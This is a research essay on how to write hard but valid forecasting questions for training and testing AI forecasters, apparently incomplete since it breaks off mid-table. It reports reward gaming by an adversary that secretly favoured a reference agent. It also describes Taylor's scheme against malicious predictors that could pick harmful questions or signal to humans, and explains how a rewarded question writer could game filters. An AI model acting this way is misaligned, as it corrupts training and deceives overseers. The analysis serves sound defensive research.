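Researchers who train game-playing agents and robots met these problems first. When they rewarded an adversary for a learner's failures, it designed impossible practice tasks, such as mazes with unreachable goals. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, a method that adds a second agent as a reference. PAIRED rewards the adversary for the difference between the two agents' results, an estimate of what decision theorists call regret. Both agents fail in an impossible maze, so the adversary gets no reward. It does best with mazes that the reference agent can solve and the learner can't yet, and these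 become harder as the learner improves. Similarly, a question writer rewarded this way would get nothing for asking about a coin toss, because the target and reference models would both forecast 50%.

PAIRED scores the reference agent by its best attempt at a maze and the learner by its average, which Dennis and colleagues found made the reward less noisy. This would go wrong in forecasting because, while one success proves that a maze can be solved, the best of several forecasts may just be the luckiest. If the reference gives a coin toss a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of heads on three attempts, one of them will get a Brier score of 0.09 whichever way the coin lands. A learner that always answers 50% scores 0.25, so the calculation gives a gap of 0.16 even though the learner could not have forecast better.

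An adversary can also widen the performance gap between the learner and the reference agent by helping the reference agent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the PAIRED researchers tried to use their method in a robotics task where the adversary could change the resistance of a robot's joints during an attempt. The adversary applied noticeably stronger forces to the learner and made the task easier for the reference agent, which taught the learner nothing. The researchers never fully worked out how it distinguished the two agents. A question writer has less opportunity to do this if both forecasters receive the same fixed text, but it could still favour the reference forecaster by choosing subjects that only the reference's training data covers.

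*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), which applied PAIRED to websites, notes that the adversary can't continue to train the learner once the reference stops improving. A forecaster that had caught up with the market would have the same problem, because the measured gap between them would be near zero even where the market was wrong.

The reference can also be too well informed. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) uses T-shaped mazes in which the goal is on the left or the right and the learner can't see which. The learner gains 1 point for finding the goal and loses 1 point for missing it. A learner that guesses averages 0, while the best policy for each maze scores 1, so the regret stays at 1 however long the learner trains. Ordinary mazes, which the learner could master, have a regret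 of at most 0.9. In theory, the adversary ends up offering only the two T-mazes, and the learner stops improving. A question writer would likewise end up asking only about coin tosses if its reference had access to future news, because every toss would produce a gap of 0.25 that the target could never close.

Beukman and colleagues train the learner on the highest-regret mazes until its behaviour settles, freeze that behaviour in those situations, and start again with an adversary that must choose from the remaining mazes. In their experiments with high irreducible regret, this did significantly better than the standard method. Other methods need no reference agent. *PACE* (2026) describes one, Prioritized Level Replay, which keeps a stock of past tasks and chooses among them using a score based on the learner's own attempts. But a forecaster also does badly on coin tosses, so a forecasting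 version would need a score that bad luck can't raise.

### Subtracting the noise from labelled examples

*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) applies the same subtraction to ordinary labelled data. Its method, RHO-LOSS, first trains a small reference model on a separate set of examples. At each step of the main model's training, it then draws a large batch, subtracts the reference model's loss on each example from the main model's, and trains on the tenth of the batch with the largest differences. Both models tend to have a high loss on a wrongly labelled example, so the subtraction mostly cancels it out.

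One test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with a tenth of the labels randomly changed. Choosing the examples with the highest loss left the model with 4% accuracy, because it kept selecting mislabeled examples. Random choice reached 50% and RHO-LOSS 60%. The reference model didn't have to be very accurate. On a million clothing photos from the web, a reference model with 62% accuracy helped the main model reach 72%, compared with 70% for random choice.

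Subtracting the reference's score from the target's is less reliable for forecasts, because both scores depend on the outcome. It works for a coin toss that both forecasters put at 50%, since their scores are equal. But if the target forecasts 90% and the reference correctly forecasts 70%, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.09 when the event happens, a difference of −0.08, and 0.81 and 0.49 when it doesn't, a difference of +0.32. A trainer who picked the largest differences would pick only the events that didn't happen, and so would train on the misses again. This hardly matters for photographs, because the correct label doesn't vary by chance. A forecasting version would have to rank questions by the distance between the two forecasts before they resolve, then keep the selected questions whatever their outcomes.

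RHO-LOSS also fared poorly in a later comparison. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, pretrained BERT, a small language model, with several supposedly faster methods and gave each the same computing time. After six hours RHO-LOSS scored 75.7 on a standard set of language tasks, against 77.1 for ordinary training. After 24 hours the scores were 77.8 and 78.3, a difference within the noise. RHO-LOSS did worse partly because scoring candidates takes computing time that ordinary training uses for learning, but ordinary training matched it even when Kaddour and colleagues ignored the extra computation. This matters for forecasting, where trainers might accept the extra computation because they run out of outcomes before they run out of computing time. A gain on mislabelled photographs is therefore weak evidence that a gap-based choice of questions would help a forecaster.

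### How many outcomes it takes to confirm a gap

If the reference is itself in doubt, outcomes have to settle which forecaster is better. Suppose the reference's Brier score is lower by 0.02 on average, and the differences on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.2. Over n questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2/√n. For a gap of 0.02 to be 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance, the trainers need

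n = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 384 questions.

Even with 384 questions, the chance of detecting a gap of 0.02 is only about even, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below 0.02 as above it. An 80% chance takes about 785 questions. A gap of 0.01 would require four times as many questions in each case.

The calculation assumes that questions are independent, but news questions often aren't. If they come in groups of five about the same event, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.25, the trainers need twice as many questions.

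Larger disagreements take far fewer questions to settle. With the target at 90%, reaching the threshold takes about 81 questions if a correct reference is at 70%, but about 784 if it is at 85%. A question writer that finds large disagreements therefore reduces the number of resolved questions needed for testing as well as training, as long as the trainers fix the set of questions before any of them resolve.

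### Disagreement among predictors

Trainers without a trusted reference can compare several untrusted forecasters. With a single opaque predictor, they see only the combined forecast and can't tell whether its hypotheses disagree. In an example from Christiano's companion post, *active learning for opaque predictors*, a predictor gives half its weight to the intended model of the world and half to a hostile rival. If the two confidently give opposite answers to a question, the combined forecast is 50%, the same as for a coin toss.

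Query by committee, a method from the early 1990s, builds the separate hypotheses on purpose. The trainers fit several models to the data they have, show all of them the same unlabelled questions, and pay for labels where the models disagree most. For Brier scores, a short identity shows what the disagreement is worth. If the members forecast p₁, p₂ and so on, with average p̄, then

average of (pᵢ − q)² = (p̄ − q)² + variance of the pᵢ.

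The left side is the members' average correctable error, and the variance on the right doesn't depend on q. Five forecasts of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% have a variance of 0.08. If the five members had the same information, their average correctable error is at least 0.08, and the trainers know this before the event resolves. Five forecasts of 50% have a variance of zero, so high variance doesn't single out a question that every member recognises as a coin toss.

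The remaining term, (p̄ − q)², is the error that the members share, and disagreement doesn't measure it. If all five give an announced plan a 40% chance and the correct probability is 20%, each has a correctable error of 0.04, but the variance is zero. Shared errors are likely because language models learn from much of the same text. Disagreement is an even weaker guide when the committee is one model sampled five times, because part of it is random variation that the trainers could remove by averaging the five answers, without any training. Some experiments in mathematics and other fields reward a question writer for disagreement among one model's samples.

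The theory of disagreement gives strong guarantees only when it assumes there is no shared error. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, in which a learner faces an arbitrary sequence of questions. For each one, it must either give a prediction within a set tolerance of a good one, or admit that it doesn't know and receive the true answer. Suppose the learner has 100 experts, one of them good. It checks whether all the experts with good records so far agree to within the tolerance. If they do, it gives one of their predictions, which must be close to the good expert's. If they don't, it asks for the answer and adjusts the experts' records. Each bad expert either starts predicting well or eventually loses its influence.

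Cohen and colleagues' algorithm depends on a similar assumption. They prove that their imitator converges to the person it imitates if the true model of that person always stays among the leading models. That assumption may not hold in forecasting, because nobody can guarantee that one of five language models is right about next year's elections.

Noise also slows the process. Suppose the good expert correctly says 70% on a series of questions and a bad one says 90%. Each outcome shifts the evidence towards the good expert by 0.22 bits on average, so it takes about 30 outcomes to make the bad one a hundred times less credible. A forecaster that followed the KWIK rules would have to keep answering "I don't know" while it waited for those outcomes.

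### Taylor's scheme

Jessica Taylor's *a scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* applies the KWIK approach to a group of predictors in which one is good, the others may be arbitrarily malicious, and nobody knows which is which. The system answers each question before it sees the next. It compares the answers of the predictors that have scored well so far. If they roughly agree, it gives the consensus answer. If they disagree significantly, it asks a person, gives the person's answer, and scores every predictor against it. Taylor hoped to prove that the number of questions put to the person would not grow much faster than the number of predictors.

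Taylor used the natural order because Christiano's version, which searches for questions that divide the predictors, could be exploited. An evil predictor could agree with the good one on everything except one bizarre question, chosen because it would do damage when a person read it. The search would find that question and show it to a person. When questions are taken as they arise, an evil predictor can't cause a particular question to be asked, and questions that come up naturally are unlikely to be harmful to ask.

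The drawback is that the predictors may disagree when the system can't stop to consult anyone. Taylor's partial remedy is to predict which questions will come up and search among them for one that divides the predictors. The search is deliberately weak, in that it shouldn't look inside the predictors or go through a huge number of possibilities. The chosen question then carries little information about their internals, so they can't use it to send the person a carefully designed message. Choosing one of 1,000 questions that the predictors had no part in writing, for example, conveys at most 10 bits.

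In the comments, Christiano doubted that the scheme would work for his tree of sub-questions, where the system's behaviour depends on very many answers. Taylor replied that if a question is unsafe to put to a person, most ways of asking it inside the tree are unsafe too. She also withdrew her criticism of the original proposal for 100,000 questions, because she had pictured far more. Christiano accepted her point about the tree but also wanted to invent problematic questions in advance, which Taylor's technique doesn't quite allow. He thought one might force the invented questions to resemble those that will really appear, which Taylor's weak search already partly does. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* gives similar advice for active learning in general, which can otherwise waste a person's time on "weird" questions that teach the learner little.

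In forecasting, a weird question is more likely to waste an outcome than to harm anyone. But a question writer that is a copy of the target has some of the power that worried Taylor, since any flaw in the target can also affect the questions meant to expose it. Her remedy applies fairly directly. Another source, such as the questions users ask, can supply a modest pool of candidates, and disagreement can be used to choose among them.

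### Average error over a category

Checking forecasts across a whole category of questions against outcomes, rather than against a reference forecaster, can expose an error that every model shares. The trainers first choose the category, then write new questions in it and subtract the fraction that resolved yes from the average forecast.

Suppose the target's forecasts average 39% on questions about announced plans, and 29% of the plans go ahead. Bosse and colleagues saw similar overestimates across their whole question set. With about 80 independent questions, this ten-point difference is 1.96 standard errors from zero, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 160. If the target is ten points too high on every question, comparing its Brier scores with those of a perfect reference would take four times as many questions. The Brier comparison tests which of the two forecasts is closer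 to the truth, and the truth is only five points from the midpoint between them, whereas comparing the average forecast with the share of plans that go ahead measures the full ten points.

A single event can affect many questions in a category. A government shutdown, for example, could delay dozens of announced plans and make a sound forecaster look far too optimistic, so the questions should cover many institutions and several months. Dividing the category more finely helps to locate an error but requires more resolved questions. Twenty subcategories with 80 questions each need 1,600, and on average one of the twenty will cross the 5% threshold by chance. Any system that chooses new questions based on the forecaster's past weaknesses, as Chen and colleagues' system does, has to guard against such false alarms.

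Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. Suppose half the plans in a category have a 90% chance of going ahead, the other half have a 10% chance, and the target answers 50% every time. Its average forecast matches the frequency of yes, but its correctable error is 0.16 on every question. A reference forecaster that could tell the two kinds of plan apart would differ from the target by about 40 percentage points on each question, and the trainers would see this before any plan had succeeded or failed.

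## How does a model write a forecasting question, and what makes a hard one valid?

Repeated misses in one category, or a wide gap between the target and a reference forecaster, are evidence of an error only if the questions are sound. Developers already use language models to write forecasting questions without rewarding them for questions that forecasters get wrong. Two such pipelines show how much work sound questions take and which faults an adversarial question writer could exploit.

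### Writing about events that haven't happened

Bosse and colleagues built their pipeline at FutureSearch, which makes AI research and forecasting tools. Each question starts from a "seed", a text that supplies the subject. The seeds were 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. Without seeds, models repeated themselves or chose topics too broad to resolve.

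An agent (a language model that can search the web) reads each seed and proposes up to seven rough questions. Without search, models wrote questions that sounded plausible but made no sense, such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when its launch had already been moved to 2026. A second agent adds definitions, dates and a source that will settle the answer. Its instructions suggest replacing vague events with countable ones. For example, it might replace "a war between China and Taiwan" with either side firing more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours.

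Three more agents each check one property:

- **Quality:** would more research and better judgement improve the forecast?
- **Ambiguity:** would informed readers agree on the outcome?
- **Resolvability:** could another agent find the answer? The checker has to open the named source and, where there is a figure, report its current value.

A question had to get the top grade from all three. Another agent made a quick forecast to catch trivial questions, but so few had forecasts below 2% or above 98% that Bosse and colleagues kept those questions. After they removed duplicates, 1,499 of the 14,073 candidates were left, or about one in nine.

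The questions were written in late September and early October 2025 about events due between mid-October and the end of December, so their wording could not reveal the outcomes. One question was whether a British sentencing bill would become law by December 31.

Outside expert forecasters rated 149 of the surviving questions. They accepted 112, called 25 resolvable but trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. (The paper prints 122 for the first group, but its own percentage and total give 112.)

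The expert who resolved 100 questions by hand would have annulled three, one because of a government shutdown and two because the named source didn't publish the necessary data. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%, compared with about 8% at Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions. But their 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the sample is too small to show that the pipeline does better. A low annulment rate can also mean that the resolver answers questions it should annul. The automated resolver annulled only five of the 1,499 questions. At the expert's rate, it would have annulled about 45, so around 40 unanswerable questions probably received a yes or a no.

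Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro vote on how each question resolves, and Claude Opus 4.5 decides when they disagree, as they did on 131 questions. Bosse and colleagues estimate that this resolver has an error rate of 4.9%, based on its four errors in the expert's sample. Opus made all five annulments. The Gemini agents tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the resolution criteria allowed the source.

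Stronger models scored better, which suggests that the questions measure some skill. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest model tested, had a Brier score of 0.179, well behind GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and within each family the larger model beat the smaller. Extra work on a question also seemed to improve scores. On 500 of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it also received forecasts on three to five related subquestions, although the research for the subquestions took place two days later and so could include fresher news.

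Gemini 3 Pro came out late in 2025, so it worked from research notes collected in October and a prompt that gave an October date. The test is fair only if the model's training data ended before the events in the questions. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that telling models to ignore information from after a given date closed only 48% of the gap between having that information and truly lacking it.

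### Can models write good questions?

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with strong track records, has a much lower opinion of model-written questions. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, describes giving ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok a detailed prompt for questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT tended to write questions about action by the United Nations, where Russia can veto Security Council resolutions. Gemini wrote questions that could be resolved only if someone published exact casualty counts and positions to the nearest kilometre. Claude set a 50% threshold for sanctions without explaining how to measure them. Grok often wrote questions that nobody could resolve until long after the fighting had ended.

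Adler used one prompt on one subject and gives no counts. Good Judgment and FutureSearch both have a commercial interest. Adler leads Good Judgment's question team and acknowledges that this job is at stake. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, mentions that Good Judgment is building its own AI tools for generating questions. FutureSearch ran its pipeline on its own agent software, and its *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* promotes the result as a benchmark that is "impossible to saturate".

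The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Adler judged first drafts, while Bosse and colleagues discarded eight of every nine drafts. Bosse and colleagues also found that models working without research invented sources, and their checkers look for the missing data and undefined thresholds that Adler criticizes. Filtering is least effective at ensuring that questions are useful. A question about a Security Council resolution against Russia may be clear, but the answer is almost certainly no. Even after filtering, the outside experts found 17% of FutureSearch's questions trivial or uninteresting. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, a critique of a public forecasting leaderboard, adds that models miss the political context that makes a question useful to decision-makers.

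Neither company reports a test in which experts rated questions by people and by models on the same subjects without knowing who wrote each one. Metaculus uses both kinds of question. In describing *MiniBench*, its series of two-week tournaments with automated questions, Metaculus accepts a loss of "some question quality" in exchange for speed.

### Writing from old news

Training requires far more questions than FutureSearch produced, and trainers want the answers immediately. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote questions from news articles that already reported the outcome. The articles came from an archive of monthly snapshots, which, unlike live web pages, don't change after publication.

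DeepSeek-V3 wrote up to three questions for each of about 248,000 articles. Most of the answers were names or places. Chandak and colleagues preferred these to yes-or-no answers because a model that guesses yes or no is right half the time, so training often rewards bad reasoning. Their example asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, checked and edited the drafts, and 7% of them made it into the final dataset, OpenForesight.

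| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| First drafts | 744,963 |
| Article clearly supports the answer, and the question looks forward | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Answer removed from the wording | 150,500 |
| Numerical answers removed | 62,279 |
| Resolves in 2024 or later | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the questions chosen as the best from their article contained the answer, although the prompt had forbidden this. Llama fixed or rejected about 90% of these questions, and a simple text search removed the rest.

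To measure the effect of filtering, Chandak and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3-8B, on three sets of questions. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it a worse forecaster, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed improved it, and training on only 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more.

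Chandak and colleagues made such comparisons on a validation set of 207 questions generated by the same method, so a fault common to all the questions would not have shown up. Training on open-ended questions alone did not improve performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and they added 2,000 of those for their final model.

As a further check, they gave a larger model each question with its source article, and it answered 95% correctly. This shows that the articles support the answers, but a question can pass this check and still contain hindsight. In the Ukrainian example, the forecaster sees only news from at least a month before the resolution date. The question's background says that parliament is about to appoint a new prime minister, which someone reading the news in mid-June might have had no reason to expect.

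### Cheap ways to make a question hard

An ordinary writer produces faulty questions by accident, but rewarding a writer for the target forecaster's high loss would encourage them, because a faulty question can produce a high loss even when the forecaster has made no mistake. The table gives an example of each main fault. The trash-can question comes from Daily Oracle, a dataset built from news, and the others are from Bosse and colleagues.

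| Fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous criteria | Will Putin and Zelensky meet before 2026? (Nothing defines "meet".) | Ask whether ten informed readers would agree on the outcome |
| Missing information | Will AI investment pass $150 billion, according to a consultancy's report that may never appear? | Open the source before accepting the question; confirm afterwards that a model with search can find the answer |
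| Over-specific details from an article | Will someone find a body in a trash can on one particular block in Detroit in early November 2024? | Ask whether anyone could have thought of the question beforehand; see whether a model without news can guess the answers |
| Coin-flip events | Will this coin land heads? | Ask whether more research would change the forecast; compare the target with a reference forecaster |
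| Wrong recorded answer | Will the US Treasury add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list? (The Gemini agents got this wrong.) | Use several resolvers, and have a person redo a sample |

An ambiguous question can give the target a bad score for a reasonable reading. Suppose the target takes "meet" to mean in person and gives a 5% chance that Putin and Zelensky will meet, but the resolver counts a video call. The target's Brier score is 0.90, even though 5% may have been the right probability for an in-person meeting.

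A question writer can turn almost any statistic, such as fentanyl seizures or corn stocks, into something close to a coin toss by choosing a threshold that it is about equally likely to exceed or miss. FutureSearch instructs the second agent to aim for forecasts between 30% and 70% and to pick the threshold with the highest uncertainty. It also requires that research should improve the forecast. This requirement matters more for an adversarial writer, because uncertainty alone doesn't distinguish a hard forecast from an impossible one.

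Wrong answers do the most damage where the target is confident. In the sanctions example, the agents found no reports of new names, but the press may not cover additions to an obscure list. Suppose a target correctly gives 1,000 events a 1% chance each, and the resolver records the wrong outcome 2% of the time, as FutureSearch's did in the sample of 100. About 30 events will be recorded as having happened, but about 20 of those records will be errors, so most of the surprises a question writer finds will be the resolver's mistakes.

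Training on such labels also teaches excessive caution. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, work out the effect on log loss when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fraction η of the outcomes are reversed. A forecaster that knows the true probabilities then does best by never going closer to 0 or 1 than

t = 2η / (1 + 2η).

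With 2% of outcomes reversed, t is 3.8%, so the forecaster would have to raise its correct 1% forecasts to almost 4%.

### Hindsight in questions from the news

The trash-can question has clear terms, a deadline and a definite answer, but nobody would have asked it before the body was found. Paleka and colleagues found many like it in Daily Oracle, the dataset from *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025). Another asks whether a recall of apple juice over arsenic will grow to cover several brands and 133,500 cases. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they acknowledge that this estimate is subjective.

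News reports describe what happened far more often than what didn't. They may cover a school closure in Nevada, but not an ordinary school day in Washington. A forecaster that knows the questions come from news articles can therefore score well by answering yes to unusually detailed ones. This puts it ahead of a forecaster that treats them as genuine questions about the future, which will score badly because it reasonably answers no.

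To test how far such shortcuts go, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer the questions without any news, using earlier questions for training and later ones for testing. For Daily Oracle, they report over 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions in the main text and up to 80% on four-choice questions in an appendix. Guessing would get 50% and 25%. After they rebuilt the dataset with a newer model and better prompts, DeBERTa still got 55% of the four-choice questions right. On yes-or-no questions written by people, its accuracy was only 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money.

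A classifier like this can also learn real regularities, such as how rarely institutions meet their deadlines, so not all of its success comes from faulty questions. But those regularities would also help it on the human-written questions, where it did little better than chance.

One partial fix is to write a second version of each question with a detail changed, such as the person or the place, so that the answer flips. Half the answers are then no, so a model can't score well by always answering yes. But if the second version of the trash-can question names the next block along, a sensible forecaster gives both versions a probability near zero and gets Brier scores of about 1 and 0. The average of 0.5 is twice as bad as the 0.25 from answering 50% to both. A question writer would earn a large reward for these pairs, and training on them would teach the target to expect absurdly specific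 events. The altered versions may also be recognisable as altered. One Daily Oracle question with the answer no asks whether the main prosecution witness in a New York trial will be "someone other than Michael Cohen", which suggests the writer started from an article about Cohen.

Dai and colleagues tried to filter out bad questions by having a model score each one from 0 to 2 on seven principles, including public interest and whether the answer was unknowable before the article appeared. A question needed at least 13 of the 14 points to pass. Four people then applied the same principles to 60 questions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.26, and they scored only 0.02 on whether the answer was unknowable before publication. With so little agreement on that principle, their ratings are unlikely to provide a reliable standard for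 an automatic filter.

Dai and colleagues defend generated questions by arguing that raw questions from forecasting sites are often worse. They judged only 28% of a sample of 50 to be well defined. One of them, "Will Jamaica beat Mexico?", gave no date. This is a good reason to filter human questions too, but it doesn't address the objection about hindsight, because the trash-can question is well defined.

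Testers can also introduce hindsight when they choose among old questions that people wrote in good faith. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 might include the question because it has resolved, but it could only have resolved to no by then, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. A forecaster that knows the test date can infer this. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the tester could have verified any possible outcome by the test date.

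### Leaks through search

A sound question can still give a misleading result if one forecaster has information from after the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions each. With the filter set to exclude later pages, at least one result directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. The filters can miss later information when websites update old pages without changing the date or show current headlines in sidebars.

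*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports less trouble with leakage. Its developers used a language model to flag search results that contained information from after the forecast date. Removing the affected forecasts did not materially change the system's score, and about 80% of those removed had no real leak. Leakage evidently depends on the search tool and the filtering, so developers have to measure it for their own system.

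A leak also lets a question writer earn a reward without finding an error. If only the reference forecaster's search results reveal the answer, the reference is over-informed, as in the T-shaped mazes. The safest remedy is to give both forecasters the same articles from a fixed archive, as Chandak and colleagues did when they compared models.

### Checks under pressure

Every check lets some faulty questions through, and rewarding the writer when the forecaster fails raises the share of accepted questions that are faulty. Suppose a filter accepts 90% of valid questions and 10% of faulty ones. If half of an ordinary writer's 1,000 drafts are valid, the filter passes 450 valid questions and 50 faulty ones, so a tenth of the accepted questions are faulty. Now suppose the reward has taught the writer to produce 900 faulty drafts and 100 valid ones. The same filter passes 90 of each, so half of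 the accepted questions are faulty.

FutureSearch's expert checked a random sample of all the questions, which is the right way to estimate the overall error rate. If the question writer were adversarial, faulty questions would be more common among those the target model appeared to fail, so a human checker would find more of them by sampling there.

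## Can a forecaster's weak spots be found before events resolve?

Some errors can be found before outcomes are known, because forecasts on related questions must be consistent with each other. If a forecaster gives Donald Trump a 50% chance of winning an election and someone other than Trump a 70% chance, at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

The inconsistency also puts a minimum on the correctable error. The two probabilities add up to 120%, so we can lower each by 10 points, from 50% and 70% to 40% and 60%. The pair's total Brier score then falls from 0.74 to 0.72 if Trump wins, and from 0.34 to 0.32 if he loses. This shows, without an outcome or a reference forecaster, that the original pair contained at least 0.02 of correctable error.

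A question writer that looked for such inconsistencies would gain nothing by asking about coin tosses, because a forecaster that gives each of two coins a 50% chance of heads, and a 25% chance that both land heads, is consistent.

### The conditional check

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into ten tests. The simplest require the probabilities for a question and its negation to add up to 100%, and two wordings of the same question to get the same probability. The conditional check requires the forecaster's probability for A, multiplied by its probability for B if A happens, to equal its probability for both.

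Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a country will hold an early election, a 40% chance that the government will lose if it does, and a 40% chance that both will happen. The first two forecasts imply 20% for both. With a, b and c for the three forecasts, Paleka and colleagues measure the violation as

v = |ab − c| / √( ab[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] + c(1 − c) ).

They also add 0.001 under the root to avoid dividing by zero. Ignoring that constant, the example gives

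0.20 / √(0.10 + 0.24) ≈ 0.34.

The denominator allows for noise. A forecaster that ran a perfect simulation of the world 400 times and counted how often each event occurred would still make small sampling errors, so its forecasts wouldn't satisfy the multiplication rule exactly. Paleka and colleagues count a violation only above 0.129, a level that such a forecaster would exceed about 1% of the time. In the example, a forecast of 27% for both events would narrowly pass.

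A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase tests but fails the conditional check with a violation of 0.41. That check requires the probability of A and B to equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A, which here would be 25% rather than 50%.

### Betting against the forecaster

The second measure treats the forecasts as prices. In the early-election example, a trader could make these three bets:

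- sell, for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if there is an early election and the government loses it;
- buy, for $20, a ticket that pays $40 if there is an early election;
- buy, for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if the government loses an early election, with a refund if there is no such election.

The trader makes $20 in every case. If there is no election, the refund covers the third bet and the trader keeps the $20 difference between the first two. If there is an election, the second ticket pays $40, and any payout on the third ticket covers the payout on the first.

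At fixed prices the trader could repeat these bets forever. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume a bookmaker who moves the prices as the trader bets, so that the trader's profit equals the improvement in log loss. The trader does best by moving the three probabilities to about 56%, 52% and 29%, which are consistent. This earns 0.049 in natural logarithms (0.07 bits) whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation, which is roughly what the trader can earn when a forecaster gives the two main parties probabilities that add up to 110%.

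This measure penalizes inconsistency more heavily when forecasts are near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation sum to 110% and yield a profit of 0.010. Forecasts of 89% and 1% sum to 90%, which is also ten points off, but yield a profit of 0.057.

### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues built forecasters from eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared their violations with their Brier scores on resolved questions. Under the betting measure, the correlation for the conditional check was 0.92 on questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. The negation check was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, respectively. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the same two sets.

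The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of 40 (ten checks, two measures and two sets of questions), so it probably overstates how well the method works. The study also tested few forecasters, and several shared an underlying model. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation exists because stronger models do better at both tasks.

More importantly for a question writer, these correlations compare whole forecasters, showing only that those with many violations tend to be less accurate than those with few. To find weak spots, a question writer needs to know whether a forecaster is least accurate on the subjects where it is least consistent, and the correlations don't show that.

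### Repairing the forecasts

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might also make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, which writes questions related to the original, asks the base model to forecast all of them, and adjusts the forecasts to the consistent probabilities that an arbitrage trader would move them to. It then returns the adjusted forecast for the original question. Further rounds repeat this process. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions, with consistency violations scored by the betting measure.

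| Repair (four rounds) | Negation violation | Conditional violation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.077 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.173 |

The last repair uses the rule that the probability of A must equal the average of its probabilities with and without another event B, weighted by how likely B is. Brier scores were better with either this repair or the paraphrase repair. The negation repair nearly eliminated negation violations, but it doubled conditional violations and made the forecasts less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that repairing forecasts to satisfy one check doesn't reliably improve their accuracy or their results on other checks.

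This may be because the repair is guaranteed to improve the two forecasts only as a pair, and ArbitrageForecaster keeps just one of them. In the Trump example, if 50% was the right probability, the repair worsens the forecast that is kept by moving it to 40%, and improves the discarded forecast for the negated question by moving it from 70% to 60%. A model that handles plain questions better than negated ones would therefore lose accuracy on the plain ones.

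The method is also expensive. Repairing one question on all ten checks takes 49 model calls, or about two cents with GPT-4o-mini, but four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question, so Paleka and colleagues tried only a few combinations.

### Writing questions to expose inconsistency

These results also showed that a model could learn to pass a fixed set of checks without forecasting any better. Paleka and colleagues suggested an adversary that writes new checks the model is likely to fail. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, built such an adversary for testing models, though not for training them. Their question writer, which they call the profiling model, works as follows:

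1. The target answers 100 existing conditional checks from Paleka and colleagues' dataset.
2. The question writer receives the 10 with the largest violations. It studies the target's reasoning, picks subjects likely to cause similar errors, and writes new questions about them.
3. The target makes five separate forecasts for each question, to reduce the effect of random variation in its answers.
4. The question writer sees the results and explores subjects close to those where the target did badly. This continues until 30 questions have violations above 0.30.
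5. The question writer produces 30 more questions like those, without a further search. The final set has about 60.

A language model then groups the questions and describes what each group has in common. According to one description, Claude 3.5 Sonnet links quantum computing too closely with artificial general intelligence. As the search against Llama-3.1-70B went on, questions about sport, politics and economics became less common, while the share about technology and AI stayed high.

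The choice of question writer mattered a great deal:

| Target | Average violation, Llama-3.1-70B as writer | Average violation, DeepSeek-R1 as writer |
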